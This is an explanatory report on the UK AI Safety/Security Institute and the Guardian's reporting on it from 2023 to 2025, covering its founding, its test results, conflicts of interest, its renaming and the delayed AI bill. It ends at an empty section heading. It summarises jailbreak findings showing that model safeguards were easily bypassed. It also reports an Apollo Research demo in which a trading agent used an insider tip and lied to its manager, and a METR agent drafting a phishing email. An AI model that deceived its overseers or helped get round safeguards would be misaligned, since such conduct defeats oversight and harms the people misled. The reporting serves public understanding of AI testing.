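# The Guardian's reporting on the UK AI Safety Institute and AI Security Institute

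## 2023: Ian Hogarth's taskforce and the founding of the AI Safety Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests the most advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and weaknesses in their safeguards. It began in 2023 as a taskforce under the technology investor Ian Hogarth, became the AI Safety Institute that November, and took its present name in February 2025. The Guardian has reported on its findings and its place in government policy, and readers can check much of that reporting against the institute's own papers.

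That check is not possible for the main events of 2023, because no Guardian article turned up on Hogarth's appointment in June, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's announcement of the institute in October, or the testing agreement at the Bletchley Park summit in November. The paper may well have covered all three. This account of 2023 relies on government documents, a House of Lords transcript and other news outlets.

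The terms "frontier AI" and "evaluation" recur throughout. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science, 2023) defined it as models that match or exceed the abilities of today's best models, so the category changes every time a better one appears. An "evaluation" is a structured test of what a model can do, or of how well its protections hold. It might test, for instance, whether a model makes a cyberattack noticeably easier for someone who could not have managed it alone.

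### A taskforce that changed its purpose

The taskforce was first meant to help the UK build and adopt AI, not to test it. *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, a government press release of 24 April 2023, announced it as the Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are AI systems trained on huge amounts of data for use in many tasks. The money would fund infrastructure for these models and public service procurement, with the first pilots in public services due within six months. Ministers wanted "sovereign" capability, meaning some of this technology would be under Britain's own control. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, promised to put safety and reliability first, but her reason was that businesses and the public would not adopt AI they did not trust.

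The emphasis had moved by 18 June, when the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* made safety research a key focus for the coming months, ahead of a global summit that Britain would host. Hogarth had founded the concert start-up Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, and had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. He would answer directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, an arrangement copied from the Covid vaccine taskforce. Two months before the announcement, the Financial Times had published his essay "We must slow down the race to God-like AI".

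The taskforce took its new name on 7 September. Its first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023) said the name changed because of the risks at the frontier, where a model that writes software well could also help attackers, and one that understands biology could help someone make a weapon. According to the report, when Hogarth arrived in June the department employed one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD and had three years of experience. Eleven weeks later the team had 50 years of combined experience. The second progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce* (Hogarth, 2023), put the figure at 150 years by 30 October.

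The total years of experience show how fast the government was hiring in a market where, as Hogarth told peers in September, private employers were offering ten times the pay. But they are an odd measure, because one professor can add more years than several junior engineers who would do most of the testing, and the total doesn't show how many models anybody has examined.

When the taskforce became an institute in November, its original work on public sector uses of AI and national capability stayed in the department as policy functions. That makes it harder to assess the boast by Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, that the £100 million was more than any other country had provided for AI safety. In April the same sum had been meant for infrastructure and procurement. By September, Hogarth said, the spending so far had gone mainly on recruiting researchers, and he had ten with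 real expertise in frontier AI.

### Why the state wanted its own testers

The taskforce made its case for public testers in September, arguing that without a neutral third party, AI companies would be "marking their own homework". Hogarth expanded on this five days later before the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), the committee's transcript, records him describing the "system card" that OpenAI published with its model GPT-4, which set out the safety tests the company had run and why it thought the model fit for release. He called such efforts earnest but thought the arrangement untenable for technology this consequential, because the company that gains from a release was the only one judging it.

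Sunak adopted the phrase in his speech at the Royal Society on 26 October, when he announced the institute. He added that companies have a reason to hurry because they compete to build the best models quickest, and that only governments can properly assess risks to national security. The institute's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023), explains that such assessments draw on very sensitive knowledge that the state holds and companies do not. It adds that outsiders could not verify the results companies reported about themselves.

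Hogarth also thought time was short. He told the peers that the computing power used for a given model had grown 100 million times in a decade and that, if he had to choose, he would call the technology underhyped.

Sunak said Britain would not "rush to regulate", since nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Testing would come first and law, perhaps, later. That conclusion does not automatically follow, because one can agree that AI companies should not mark their own homework and still want the outside testers to have the power to fail a model.

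Outside testers also need access to the model, and the government's statements on whether it had that access are not fully consistent. The June press release reported that companies had committed to "early or priority access". Two months later, in TIME's *Ian Hogarth*, Hogarth declined to say what type of access, if any, the government had secured. Sunak told the Royal Society that the companies had "already trusted the UK with privileged access". Four days later, the second progress report from the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said the team had been working with companies since June "to secure" the access they had promised. Most likely, some access existed by the autumn and the full promise was still under negotiation.

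### Hogarth's money

Hogarth was an awkward choice to lead a body that would examine AI companies, because he was a venture capitalist with stakes in some of them. Baroness Stowell, who chaired the Lords committee, raised this with him in public. Hogarth replied that he had gone through every investment with Sarah Munby, the department's most senior civil servant, and was selling the ones that overlapped with the taskforce. He was working unpaid and saw "some definite lunacy" in giving up valuable shares to do the job. Stowell was friendly but pressed for publication, and said she might write to the secretary of state to ask for it.

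The details are now public. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, in a version updated in February 2025, lists four holdings that fell directly within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He sold the first three. He also sold his stake in Faculty, an AI company that the department had judged out of scope and that became one of the taskforce's partners. The sale prices were those of June 2023, when he became chair, so that he could not profit from anything that happened afterwards. For Stability AI the register records no sale, only arrangements under which he will make no personal gain. (Stability AI's head of public policy sat beside him at the Lords hearing and welcomed his appointment.)

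This deals fairly well with the worry that Hogarth might enrich himself, but it relies more on trust where his continuing role at Plural is concerned. He remained a general partner there, and agreed to stay out of its decisions about companies within the institute's scope and not to pass on non-public information. The government also promised regular checks.

Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023) looked beyond the chair, asking what motivated the British strategy, whether public money was going towards private benefit, and what rules bound the taskforce's other members. The taskforce replied that all appointments would comply with the department's normal conflicts of interest policy. This answer does not show what interests each member held.

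### Distant dangers and present ones

A second complaint was about the taskforce's subject matter. Baroness Harding told Hogarth that his advisory board had no ethicist and nobody from civic society, and that he seemed to be building a team from a single discipline. Three of the board's seven initial members were national security officials, including the director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Neil Lawrence, professor of machine learning at Cambridge, supported the taskforce in general but asked why the Ministry of Defence was not doing this kind of security work.

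Hogarth asked the committee for patience, as he was eleven weeks into the job. He called the order of work "a sequencing challenge" and said he had started with cyber and biology because experts were warning of serious risks in both areas. He cited WannaCry, the ransomware attack that disrupted more than 80 NHS trusts, as a security problem that had affected ordinary patients. He also pointed to one board member from outside AI and security, the general practitioner Helen Stokes-Lampard.

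This objection grew as the summit approached. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reported that some experts saw too much attention being paid to speculative catastrophe and too little to the harm AI was already doing. The Institute for Government (2023), a think tank, noted criticism of the narrow guest list and a "doom-laden" focus on hypothetical risks. Sunak's speech on 26 October partly addressed these criticisms. He said that losing control of AI was unlikely and nothing to lose sleep over, and that some experts thought it would never happen, but that the consequences would be grave enough that leaders had to take it seriously. He said the institute would examine everything from bias and misinformation to the extreme risks.

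The taskforce had by then partly responded to its critics. In October it brought in Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's team on the ethics of machine learning, to work on social harms, and it made societal harm one of the four themes of its summit demonstrations. The new AI Safety Institute did less to address the concentration of power. In Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023), Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, one of three civil society representatives at the summit table, praised the testing commitments but feared "further entrenching the dominance of a handful of private actors". Donelan concedes in her foreword to the founding document that AI could concentrate unaccountable power in few hands, but none of the AI Safety Institute's four areas of testing covers that risk.

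### What the companies agreed to at Bletchley

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking site of the Second World War. On the first day, all the countries present, including China and the United States, endorsed a declaration about the risks of AI. On the second day, a smaller group reached the testing agreement. It included ten countries, the European Union, and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI. Information Age's *Bletchley Park AI summit takeaways* noted that China did not sign the agreement and that it was not legally binding.

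In his closing remarks, published as *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) spoke of a "landmark agreement" to work together on testing new models before their release. The text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is a chair's statement, the host's record of what the meeting concluded, and its wording is softer. Those present "acknowledged" that developers and governments should assess the risks of new models before and after deployment. Governments "plan" to invest in testing and to share results where they safely can. No company undertakes in the text to hand over a particular model, to wait for a result, or to hold back a release if the result is bad.

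The statement gives governments a growing role in external testing of models "developed within their countries". That wording matters particularly for Britain because most of the companies AISI wanted to test were American. Ben Brooks of Stability AI had told the Lords that the frontier models came from a few companies, all in the San Francisco Bay Area, though this overlooks Google DeepMind's London base. The statement preserves the responsibilities of governments wherever a model is in use, but it gives them no right of access to models, so a British test of an American model before release would depend on the developer's consent.

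The supportive quotations that the UK government (2023) published that day included a caveat from Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister: "Voluntary commitments are good but will not be meaningful without more accountability." Sunak did not really dispute this. According to Guernsey Press' *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* (2023), he thought "binding requirements" would probably be necessary, but that this was the moment to move quickly without laws.

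### The institute's powers on paper

The UK government launched AISI the same day. Its *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* announced that Hogarth would stay on as chair and that the advisory board would carry over, and it included welcoming statements from the heads of the companies whose models the institute would test. AISI's founding document gives it the mission "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI, and three functions: running evaluations, doing basic safety research, and passing information between governments, companies, academics and the public.

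The evaluations were to cover four areas:

- misuse, such as help with cybercrime or with chemical and biological weapons
- effects on society, including bias, manipulation and harm to democracy
- the security of the systems themselves, including how easily attackers get past their safeguards
- loss of control, for example a model that deceives its operators or copies itself

The institute could also look at narrow, specialised systems with a high potential for harm, so its remit was wider than the term "frontier AI" implies.

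The institute's powers were much narrower than its remit. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said that the institute was not a regulator, would not label any system "safe", and was not responsible for release decisions. Its evaluations were not pass/fail tests, and the department warned that they might miss the limits of what a model could do or fail to show that its safeguards worked. This was much more modest than Sunak's promise a week earlier of "peace of mind" for the British people.

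There is no Guardian account to compare with these terms, so this paragraph uses other newspapers. The Guernsey Press reported in its headline that the firms had agreed to "vet" models before release, a word that suggests release could be refused. The Irish Times' *AI will render all jobs obsolete, Elon Musk tells AI safety summit* (2023) came closer to the terms by describing a voluntary agreement to let governments test the latest models, but it listed Ireland as a signatory, and the published statement does not name Ireland.

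The institute's funding was more secure than its access to models, though not guaranteed. The government promised to maintain the taskforce's 2024 to 2025 funding every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed that much. It also gave the institute priority on new public supercomputers. On access, the document said only that the government "will seek" from companies what they had pledged to the taskforce. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, counted 23 technical researchers by February 2024, and the first test results were published later that year.

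## 2024: The first test results and the dispute over the institute's role

The AI Safety Institute (2024) published its first findings on 9 February, in a paper on how it planned to test AI models. Dan Milmo's Guardian report on the paper, *AI safeguards can easily be broken, UK Safety Institute finds* (2024), appeared by the following day. Both deal mainly with large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The results are now out of date, because safeguards and capabilities have both changed greatly since. In May 2026, however, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) still reported that AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested.

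### How AISI tested models

AISI described four types of test. Automated tests put large sets of questions to a model to get a quick but shallow measure of what it knows. In red-teaming, specialists act as malicious users and try to break the safeguards meant to stop the model from giving harmful help. Human uplift studies measure how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with existing tools such as a search engine. In *Our First Year*, AISI's director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, later likened these studies to randomised controlled trials, with novices or computer science undergraduates as the users. Agent tests examine what a model can do when it has tools such as a web browser and carries out a plan with little supervision.

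Uplift studies come closest to measuring danger. A model that answers hard questions about viruses may not make anyone more dangerous if a web search gives the same answers. But in May 2024 AISI was still running its uplift studies, and nearly all the figures it published that spring came from other kinds of test.

### What the February headline rested on

Milmo's headline is close to AISI's own wording, since "LLM safeguards can be easily bypassed" was one of its four findings on misuse. AISI had tried a range of methods with Faculty AI, a London consultancy whose part in the tests Milmo left out. The simplest method worked immediately and got the model to help with a "dual-use" task, meaning one with both harmless and harmful applications. More elaborate methods took a couple of hours and were within reach of fairly unskilled people. In some cases, a request for harmful information did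 not trigger the safeguards at all. The headline is fair, but AISI did not report how often the safeguards failed or name the models or the task.

On cyberattacks, AISI thought LLMs might help novices with "a limited number of tasks". The security firm Trail of Bits had divided an attack into stages and then tasks, and scored the model on each task against the performance of experts. Nobody measured how novices managed without a model. AISI acknowledged this, but the Guardian did not report it. The omission matters because without that comparison the finding is closer to expert opinion than to measurement. AISI's example was also milder than the word "cyberattack" suggests. A model had invented a convincing persona for a simulated social network, and AISI wrote that someone could "hypothetically" turn one such persona into thousands with little effort. The Guardian left out that qualification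 in its standfirst, the summary under the headline, where it wrote that LLMs can "help spread disinformation".

The comparison with web search was more reassuring. In many cases chatbots gave users broadly the same level of information as search engines, though sometimes faster. Chatbots could also coach a user through a problem, which a search engine cannot, but they were wrong so often that they might leave a novice worse off. This comparison was probably the paper's most useful result for judging the danger in early 2024. However, the accuracy of LLMs on 101 microbiology questions had risen from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023.

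AISI also studied bias, which was removed from its remit a year later. It repeated an earlier academic study with newer and more varied image generators and found that the prompt "a poor white person" still sometimes produced images of people with mostly non-white faces. Milmo described this as research that AISI had cited, but AISI had rerun the experiment itself. It also designed its own test, in which an LLM gave career advice to invented teenagers. When a teenager interested in French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended diplomacy 93% of the time. When the parents were less affluent, it did so 13% of the time and mostly suggested becoming a historian.

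The article's most striking claim, made in both the standfirst and the opening sentence, was that AI can deceive its users. This came from a trading agent tested by Apollo Research, one of AISI's partners, which had put an LLM in charge of a fictional company's share portfolio and told it that insider trading was illegal. The model then received messages about looming bankruptcy and a tip about a merger. It acted on the tip 70% of the time, and it frequently lied when its manager asked about inside information. Milmo made a small error in writing that the agent sold shares, when in fact it bought them. It matters more that the article left out the AI Safety Institute's caveat that this was "a demo of a single example", from which nobody could conclude how likely such behaviour was in real use. The institute also said that the demonstrations at the Bletchley summit, including this one, were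 not an attempt at "robust evaluations research".

In another, less alarming demonstration in the same group, the research lab METR told an agent to steal a volunteer student's login details. The agent researched the student well and drafted a persuasive email, but could not finish setting up an account to send it from.

Milmo's report covered the caveats about AISI itself better than those about its experiments. He told readers that the institute had not named the models, lacked the capacity to test every release, did not aim to declare any system safe, and was "not a regulator". That last phrase was already in the founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and in February AISI added that it provided "a secondary check". Guardian readers would therefore have had a good idea of how little power the institute had, but less idea of how preliminary some of its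 experiments were.

### Five unnamed models in May

AISI published fuller results in May, just before a second AI summit, held in Seoul. The Guardian again based its report on a published document, under the headline *AI chatbots’ safeguards can be easily bypassed, say UK researchers*. It noted that the government declined to name the five models, saying only that the public already had access to them. The AI Safety Institute's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* refers to them only as Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow.

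According to the Guardian's standfirst, all five systems were "highly vulnerable" to jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to answer despite its safeguards. AISI's jailbreak results cover only four, and AISI did not explain why Yellow is missing. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* (2024) gave the right number. The Guardian's mistake is understandable, because AISI introduced five models and then wrote that "all tested LLMs" were vulnerable.

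When AISI asked harmful questions without using attacks, most of the four models complied with relatively few of them, though Green complied with up to 28% of a set that AISI had written privately. When the researchers used attacks they had prepared, every model complied with almost every question at least once in five attempts. The harmful answers may well have been correct. AISI did not grade them for accuracy, but it found that the attacks barely reduced the number of correct answers to harmless questions on similar subjects.

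The word "easily" in the headline certainly describes the experience of AISI's researchers, but it may not describe that of ordinary users. AISI's own staff had designed and tuned the attacks. They considered the attacks basic, but said they still needed better ways to judge how plausibly ordinary users would find and use them. Counting a success in any of five attempts also favours the attacker, but this is a weaker reason for caution because a real attacker can try again too.

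The Guardian also reported that several models showed expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology. This matches the findings of the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which had asked the models more than 600 questions and compared their answers with those of human specialists, who could search the web and spend up to an hour on each question. Most models did about as well as the specialists, but only two experts answered the basic biology questions and only three answered the advanced chemistry ones. The questions tested knowledge, and AISI had yet to test whether a model could plan and carry out scientific work over a longer period.

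The models were much weaker in other areas. The best model solved more than half of a set of hacking puzzles for high-school students but made little progress on puzzles for university students, and the Guardian reported both results. Working as agents, two models completed 20–40% of software tasks that would take a skilled engineer less than an hour, and none of the longer ones.

Each developer received the detailed findings on its own model, but the public could not find out which chatbot was Green. This was probably a sensible compromise for an institute that depended on the companies' goodwill, but it left users with a warning they could not act on. All five models were already on the market, so the results also gave no information about pre-deployment testing, the main promise of the Bletchley agreement. In its *Fourth progress report* (2024), the AI Safety Institute did say that it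 had tested one frontier model before release, which it did not name, and promised to share more "in due course".

### Marc Warner's case for standards

A few days after the February paper, Milmo published an interview with Marc Warner, the chief executive of Faculty, which Faculty AI has reprinted on its website. Warner said he had never seen anything in government move as fast as AISI. But he worried that Britain, having taken the lead in testing, could end up "on the hook" for scrutinising a great many models, and that AISI would be "red teaming everything" and build up a backlog. He wanted AISI to set standards for testing so that other governments and companies could do it themselves.

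AISI's admission that it could not test every release supports him. Hogarth hoped to more than double his technical staff, to between 50 and 60, by the end of the year. China Daily relayed a Financial Times report, based on unnamed sources, that the companies wanted faster tests and wanted to know what would happen if AISI found a fault. The government said it "would expect" developers to deal with any risks before launch, according to MSPoweruser's *Tech giants like Microsoft, OpenAI want clearer rules for AI models*.

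Warner's plan has two weaknesses. AISI said in the same month that the field had "virtually no established standards of best practice", and it is hard to see how anyone could write good standards without first running many tests. Also, if companies test their own models, however well, they are still judging themselves unless an outsider checks the results. His idea works better for ordinary models than for the few most capable ones, which AISI planned to focus on.

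The department's reply to the Guardian did not address the backlog. A spokesperson said that governments had "a key role" in testing and listed what AISI was doing. In May the institute released Inspect, its testing software, for anyone to use, and by November other governments and some leading developers had adopted it, according to Ilott and Leung. AISI also kept testing models itself, and evaluated 16 in its first year.

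### Faculty's other business

Milmo disclosed in the interview that Faculty had contracts with AISI, including one to help test whether models would breach their own safety guidelines. Warner's position could have hurt or helped his company. An institute that tested less might buy less help, but if many governments and companies tested to a common standard, they would need the kind of expertise Faculty sells.

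The Guardian returned to Faculty on 7 January 2025 with *AI firm with government ties is developing military drone tech* (Jolly, 2025), which covered the company's defence work and appeared online as *British AI startup with government ties is developing tech for military drones* (2025). The main evidence is a press release from Hadean, a British start-up working with Faculty on identifying subjects, tracking moving objects and drone swarms. Jolly also used government contract disclosures and comments from Faculty and its critics. The article says only that "it is understood" that the work with Hadean did not include weapons targeting, an important point for which it names no source. Faculty would not say whether it was working on drones that could use lethal force, citing confidentiality agreements.

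Faculty's ties to OpenAI matter more for AISI than the drones in the article's headline. Faculty resells OpenAI's models and had tested the company's o1 model before its release. In November 2024 AISI had hired Faculty to survey how people use LLMs for crime, and expected it to be "a significant strategic collaborator" of the team working on safeguards. The government's earlier defence was that Faculty was not "conflicted through the development of their own model". That is true, but Faculty earns money from OpenAI's models and so has an interest in them.

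Natalie Bennett, a Green peer, objected that Faculty was acting as both poacher and gamekeeper. Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of economic law at Bristol, asked how the company kept its advice to AISI unbiased and avoided exploiting what it learned there in its other business. Faculty pointed to a decade of work on AI safety and "rigorous ethical policies", and the department declined to discuss individual contracts. Jolly's article does not show that Faculty skewed a test. Faculty's van der Lem later told Sifted, a news site, that lots of people had got in touch after the story and "treated it as an advert".

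The Guardian disclosed in its 2025 article that its ultimate owner, the Scott Trust, invests in a venture capital firm that holds a minority stake in Faculty. Faculty's reprint of the 2024 interview has no such disclosure, though the original may have included one.

### Testing without the power to say no

Warner wanted AISI to do less of the testing, while others wanted its tests to have consequences. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024), published three days before the May results, argued that voluntary testing was failing. A search found no Guardian article on it. The paper compared the arrangement to testing a new drug by the manufacturer's own standards, with no regulator able to refuse approval. Citing recent press reports, it said that three of the four major developers had not given AISI the early access it had requested to their latest models. Even when AISI did get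 access, it could usually only prompt a model, not inspect the training data. A company could also change the model after the test and release a version AISI had never seen.

The Ada Lovelace Institute therefore wanted a law that would force companies to hand over models and training data, and would let AISI and other regulators block a release. But it also held that tests of a model reveal little about the safety of the products built on it, and if that is right, a test result is a weak reason to block the model's release. To address this, it wanted AISI to work with the regulators of particular sectors and test products where people use them. It acknowledged that this would be expensive, since established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year.

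AISI gave a more positive account of access that same month. Its AI Safety Institute progress report described "real engagement" from the leading companies on pre-deployment testing, and defended the Sunak government's view that premature regulation could damage innovation. Both accounts may be accurate, because engagement is not the same as access. In November, Ilott and Leung named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that had worked with AISI to test their most advanced models, but did not say how many of the 16 evaluations took place before release. They also welcomed the new Labour government's plan to give the institute a basis in law, which they called a critical step towards the "power and independence" it needed.

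## 2025: From Safety to Security, and the delayed AI bill

The government renamed AISI the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ten days later, the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the AI bill, which was meant to give the institute a basis in law, until the summer at the earliest. The institute did not get that legal basis in 2025.

### The announcement in Munich

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the institute in a speech at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, tied the new name to "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

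AISI would set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and one of the team's first subjects would be how to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children. AISI would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the research arm of the Ministry of Defence, to assess the "dual-use scientific capabilities" of frontier AI, according to *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*.

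Kyle also told AISI to take a leading role in testing models from any country, "open or closed". AISI can examine open models without the developer's consent because anyone can download them. But Kyle said the government could not discuss the results publicly and would share them with allies. The Guardian's 2024 reports had relied on findings that AISI published, so the newspaper would have less to report about this part of AISI's work.

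The same press release announced an agreement with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. The government's new Sovereign AI unit, rather than AISI, arranged the agreement. It covered the use of AI in public services and scientific research, and ministers hoped to sign similar ones with other companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he looked forward to exploring how Claude could help government agencies, and that the company would keep working with AISI on evaluations. Anthropic was therefore a possible supplier to the government whose institute tested its models. Critics of the renaming could reasonably ask whether the institute would go easy on Claude, though the agreement does not show that it would.

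The government said in its press release that AISI "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Bias had been part of AISI's remit since 2023, and it had published its own tests for bias in 2024. Freedom of speech had never been one of its areas of testing, but ministers may have been thinking of its interest in manipulation and misinformation, which a hostile reader could describe as policing speech.

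### Had AISI always been about security?

Kyle said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change". Ian Hogarth, still its chair, said the focus had been on security from the start. There is a good deal of truth in this, since Hogarth had started with cyber-attacks and biology, and most of the results AISI published in 2024 were about hacking, dangerous science and weak safeguards. Someone who knew only those results might well have found "security" the more accurate word.

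Kyle also argued in Munich that AISI's staff were scientists and should not be ruling on what counts as discrimination. People disagree about fairness for political reasons, and a technical body that takes sides may lose the trust it needs when it warns about weapons. This is probably the best case for narrowing the remit, but it is weaker as a description of AISI's earlier work. AISI's 2024 test of careers advice measured how a model treated richer and poorer teenagers without anyone having to decide what fairness requires.

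The claim of continuity also grew stronger than the evidence for it. In a written statement to Parliament on 24 February, Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, said the name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". "Always" is too strong. Sunak's original plan for the institute had included bias and misinformation. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, an article for Fortune, pointed out that AISI had even invited grant applications on social questions such as the manipulation of public opinion. And the government called the announcement a "reset" in the very press release where Kyle promised that nothing would change. The fairest reading is that most of the work stayed as it was and that ministers cut one part of it, at least as a stated priority. (AISI still did some research on AI's social effects afterwards.)

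A search for a Guardian article on the renaming itself found none. The objections that follow all appeared elsewhere.

The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes Michael Birtwistle, an associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who was "deeply concerned" to see bias explicitly cut from AISI's scope. He cited scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting such harms could turn the public against AI. Ministers should have found this argument hard to dismiss, because Kyle had said in Munich that businesses would only use AI they could trust. Birtwistle also said it was unclear who would now deal with these harms if AISI did not. Fortune asked the government much the same question and had received no reply when it published.

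Ten days after the speech, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chaired the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, that his department was handling bias in other ways. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of solutions to bias and discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance, which is meant to ensure that the economy adopts AI responsibly. The government was therefore still working on bias, but neither programme, as Kyle describes it, tests the most capable models for bias before or after release, which AISI had been in a position to do.

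Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking organisation Full Fact, called the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". He told The Independent he was particularly worried that if the government stopped addressing what data goes into AI models, the largest internet platforms would decide for themselves. The worry is serious, but the renaming changed little in this respect because AISI usually had no access to training data.

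Meyer's criticism that AISI no longer appeared to be focusing on the danger of AI running out of control was mistaken, because that danger was still in its remit. The press release could easily give that impression, since all its examples are of people misusing AI. In Munich, however, Kyle said that AISI's scientists wanted to understand how AI "could undermine human control", and that losing control of advanced systems would be catastrophic. He repeated in his letter to Onwurah that risks might come from the models themselves. Ministers would be talking about loss of control much more by the autumn of 2026.

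### The objection to the defence partnership

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the large technology companies, objected to the renaming for a different reason. Khlaaf (2025), its chief AI scientist, took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to the use of frontier AI in defence and national security, at a time when the leading companies were announcing their own military and security work. Her statement did not mention bias.

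Khlaaf argued that attackers can exploit weaknesses in the models and may be able to extract sensitive data used to train them. A defence ministry that relies on such a model therefore takes on a new vulnerability that is hard to patch, she said. She welcomed the signs that AISI might investigate this, but feared that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" would clear the systems for use before they were ready. She also wanted evaluations kept separate from partnerships with industry.

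The announcements only partly support her reading. Kyle described a partnership to assess what models can do, and he did not say that the Ministry of Defence would deploy them as a result. AISI did not certify systems as safe in any case. But her point about independence does not depend on the military side. Kyle said in Munich that AISI's work was "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with the companies at the frontier, and a tester that needs those companies' goodwill has a reason to be careful about criticising them. The government had promised a law that could have reduced that dependence.

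### The Guardian's exclusive on the AI bill

*UK delays plans to regulate AI as ministers seek to align with Trump administration*, an exclusive by Eleni Courea, appeared in the Guardian on 24 February 2025, the same day as Kyle's letter to Onwurah. It relied on unnamed Labour sources, three of them according to City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays*. Ministers had planned to publish a short AI bill before Christmas, but it would now not appear before the summer.

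The bill mattered to AISI because it would have required companies to hand over their large language models for testing. *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025) describes this as making the voluntary agreements of November 2023 legally binding. The requirement would have gone further than that, since the Bletchley text did not promise AISI any particular model. AISI would no longer have had to persuade developers to share their models, and could have published unwelcome results with less fear of losing access to later ones.

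None of the accounts of the bill mentions a power to block a release. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* used the word "vetted", which had caused confusion in 2023, but described only a requirement that companies provide new models to AISI. That would fit Kyle's insistence in Munich that testing was "not a barrier to market access". The bill would have addressed the complaint that AISI could not always get access to models, but it would not have satisfied the Ada Lovelace Institute, which wanted regulators to be able to refuse approval. It is also unclear how the bill would have worked against a company based in California.

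Courea's sources establish the delay well enough. They were inside the governing party, the department did not deny the report when the Guardian asked about the bill a month later, and no bill appeared. They are less reliable on how far the bill had progressed. According to Computing, a senior Labour source told the Guardian that there were still "no hard proposals" for the legislation, while another suggested that a bill had been ready before Christmas. Both could be true if ministers had a draft and then reopened the policy behind it, or one of the sources may have been less involved in the work.

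The motive is the weakest part of the Guardian's report. The headline puts alignment with Donald Trump's administration first, but according to Computing, one of the sources said ministers feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies, which is a slightly different reason. The two overlap because most of the companies are American, but a government can worry about investment under any president. The timing also counts against Trump being the only reason. Many had expected the bill soon after Labour won the election in July 2024, four months before Trump was elected, so something else must account for the first part of the delay. Lewis Silkin's *UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US* (2025), a law firm's note on the Guardian's report, is suitably careful and refers only to "indications" that Britain might be seeking alignment.

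There was circumstantial evidence, though. Two weeks before the exclusive, Britain and the United States had both refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, where the American vice-president, JD Vance, attacked excessive regulation. Meyer saw the renaming as part of the same strategy of aligning with Trump. The British government said it had refused because the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal with harder questions of national security. That reason was convenient, though it may have been sincere, and it is close to the opposite of Vance's complaint.

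In March, Onwurah told the Guardian on the record that she had understood in late 2024 that the bill was "coming soon", but now doubted it. Her committee had asked the science minister, Patrick Vallance, whether the absence of a bill was a response to Vance and Elon Musk's criticism of Europe's approach. She did not claim to have proof of this suspicion, but a named committee chair from the governing party is a stronger source than an anonymous one. The department replied, in a passage Jackson quotes from the Guardian, that ministers were "continuing to refine" their proposals and would hold a public consultation "in due course". It gave no date and did not address the question about America.

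The Guardian's publisher, Guardian Media Group, has a commercial tie to OpenAI, which the bill would have affected. On 14 February 2025, the day the institute was renamed, the two companies announced a partnership to bring Guardian journalism to ChatGPT users (OpenAI, 2025).

The case for waiting was reasonable. Britain had more frontier AI testers than any other government, by Kyle's account, and they had got that far through cooperation. AISI might have lost some of its existing access if a new law annoyed American companies or the US president, and Britain would have taken the blame alone because no other country had a comparable law. Some of the economic evidence for waiting was much weaker. Jackson cites a Microsoft report that put the cost of a five-year delay in rolling out AI at more than £150 billion. But Microsoft sells AI, and companies would not need five years to comply with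 a requirement to let AISI test a model.

### From a short bill to a comprehensive one

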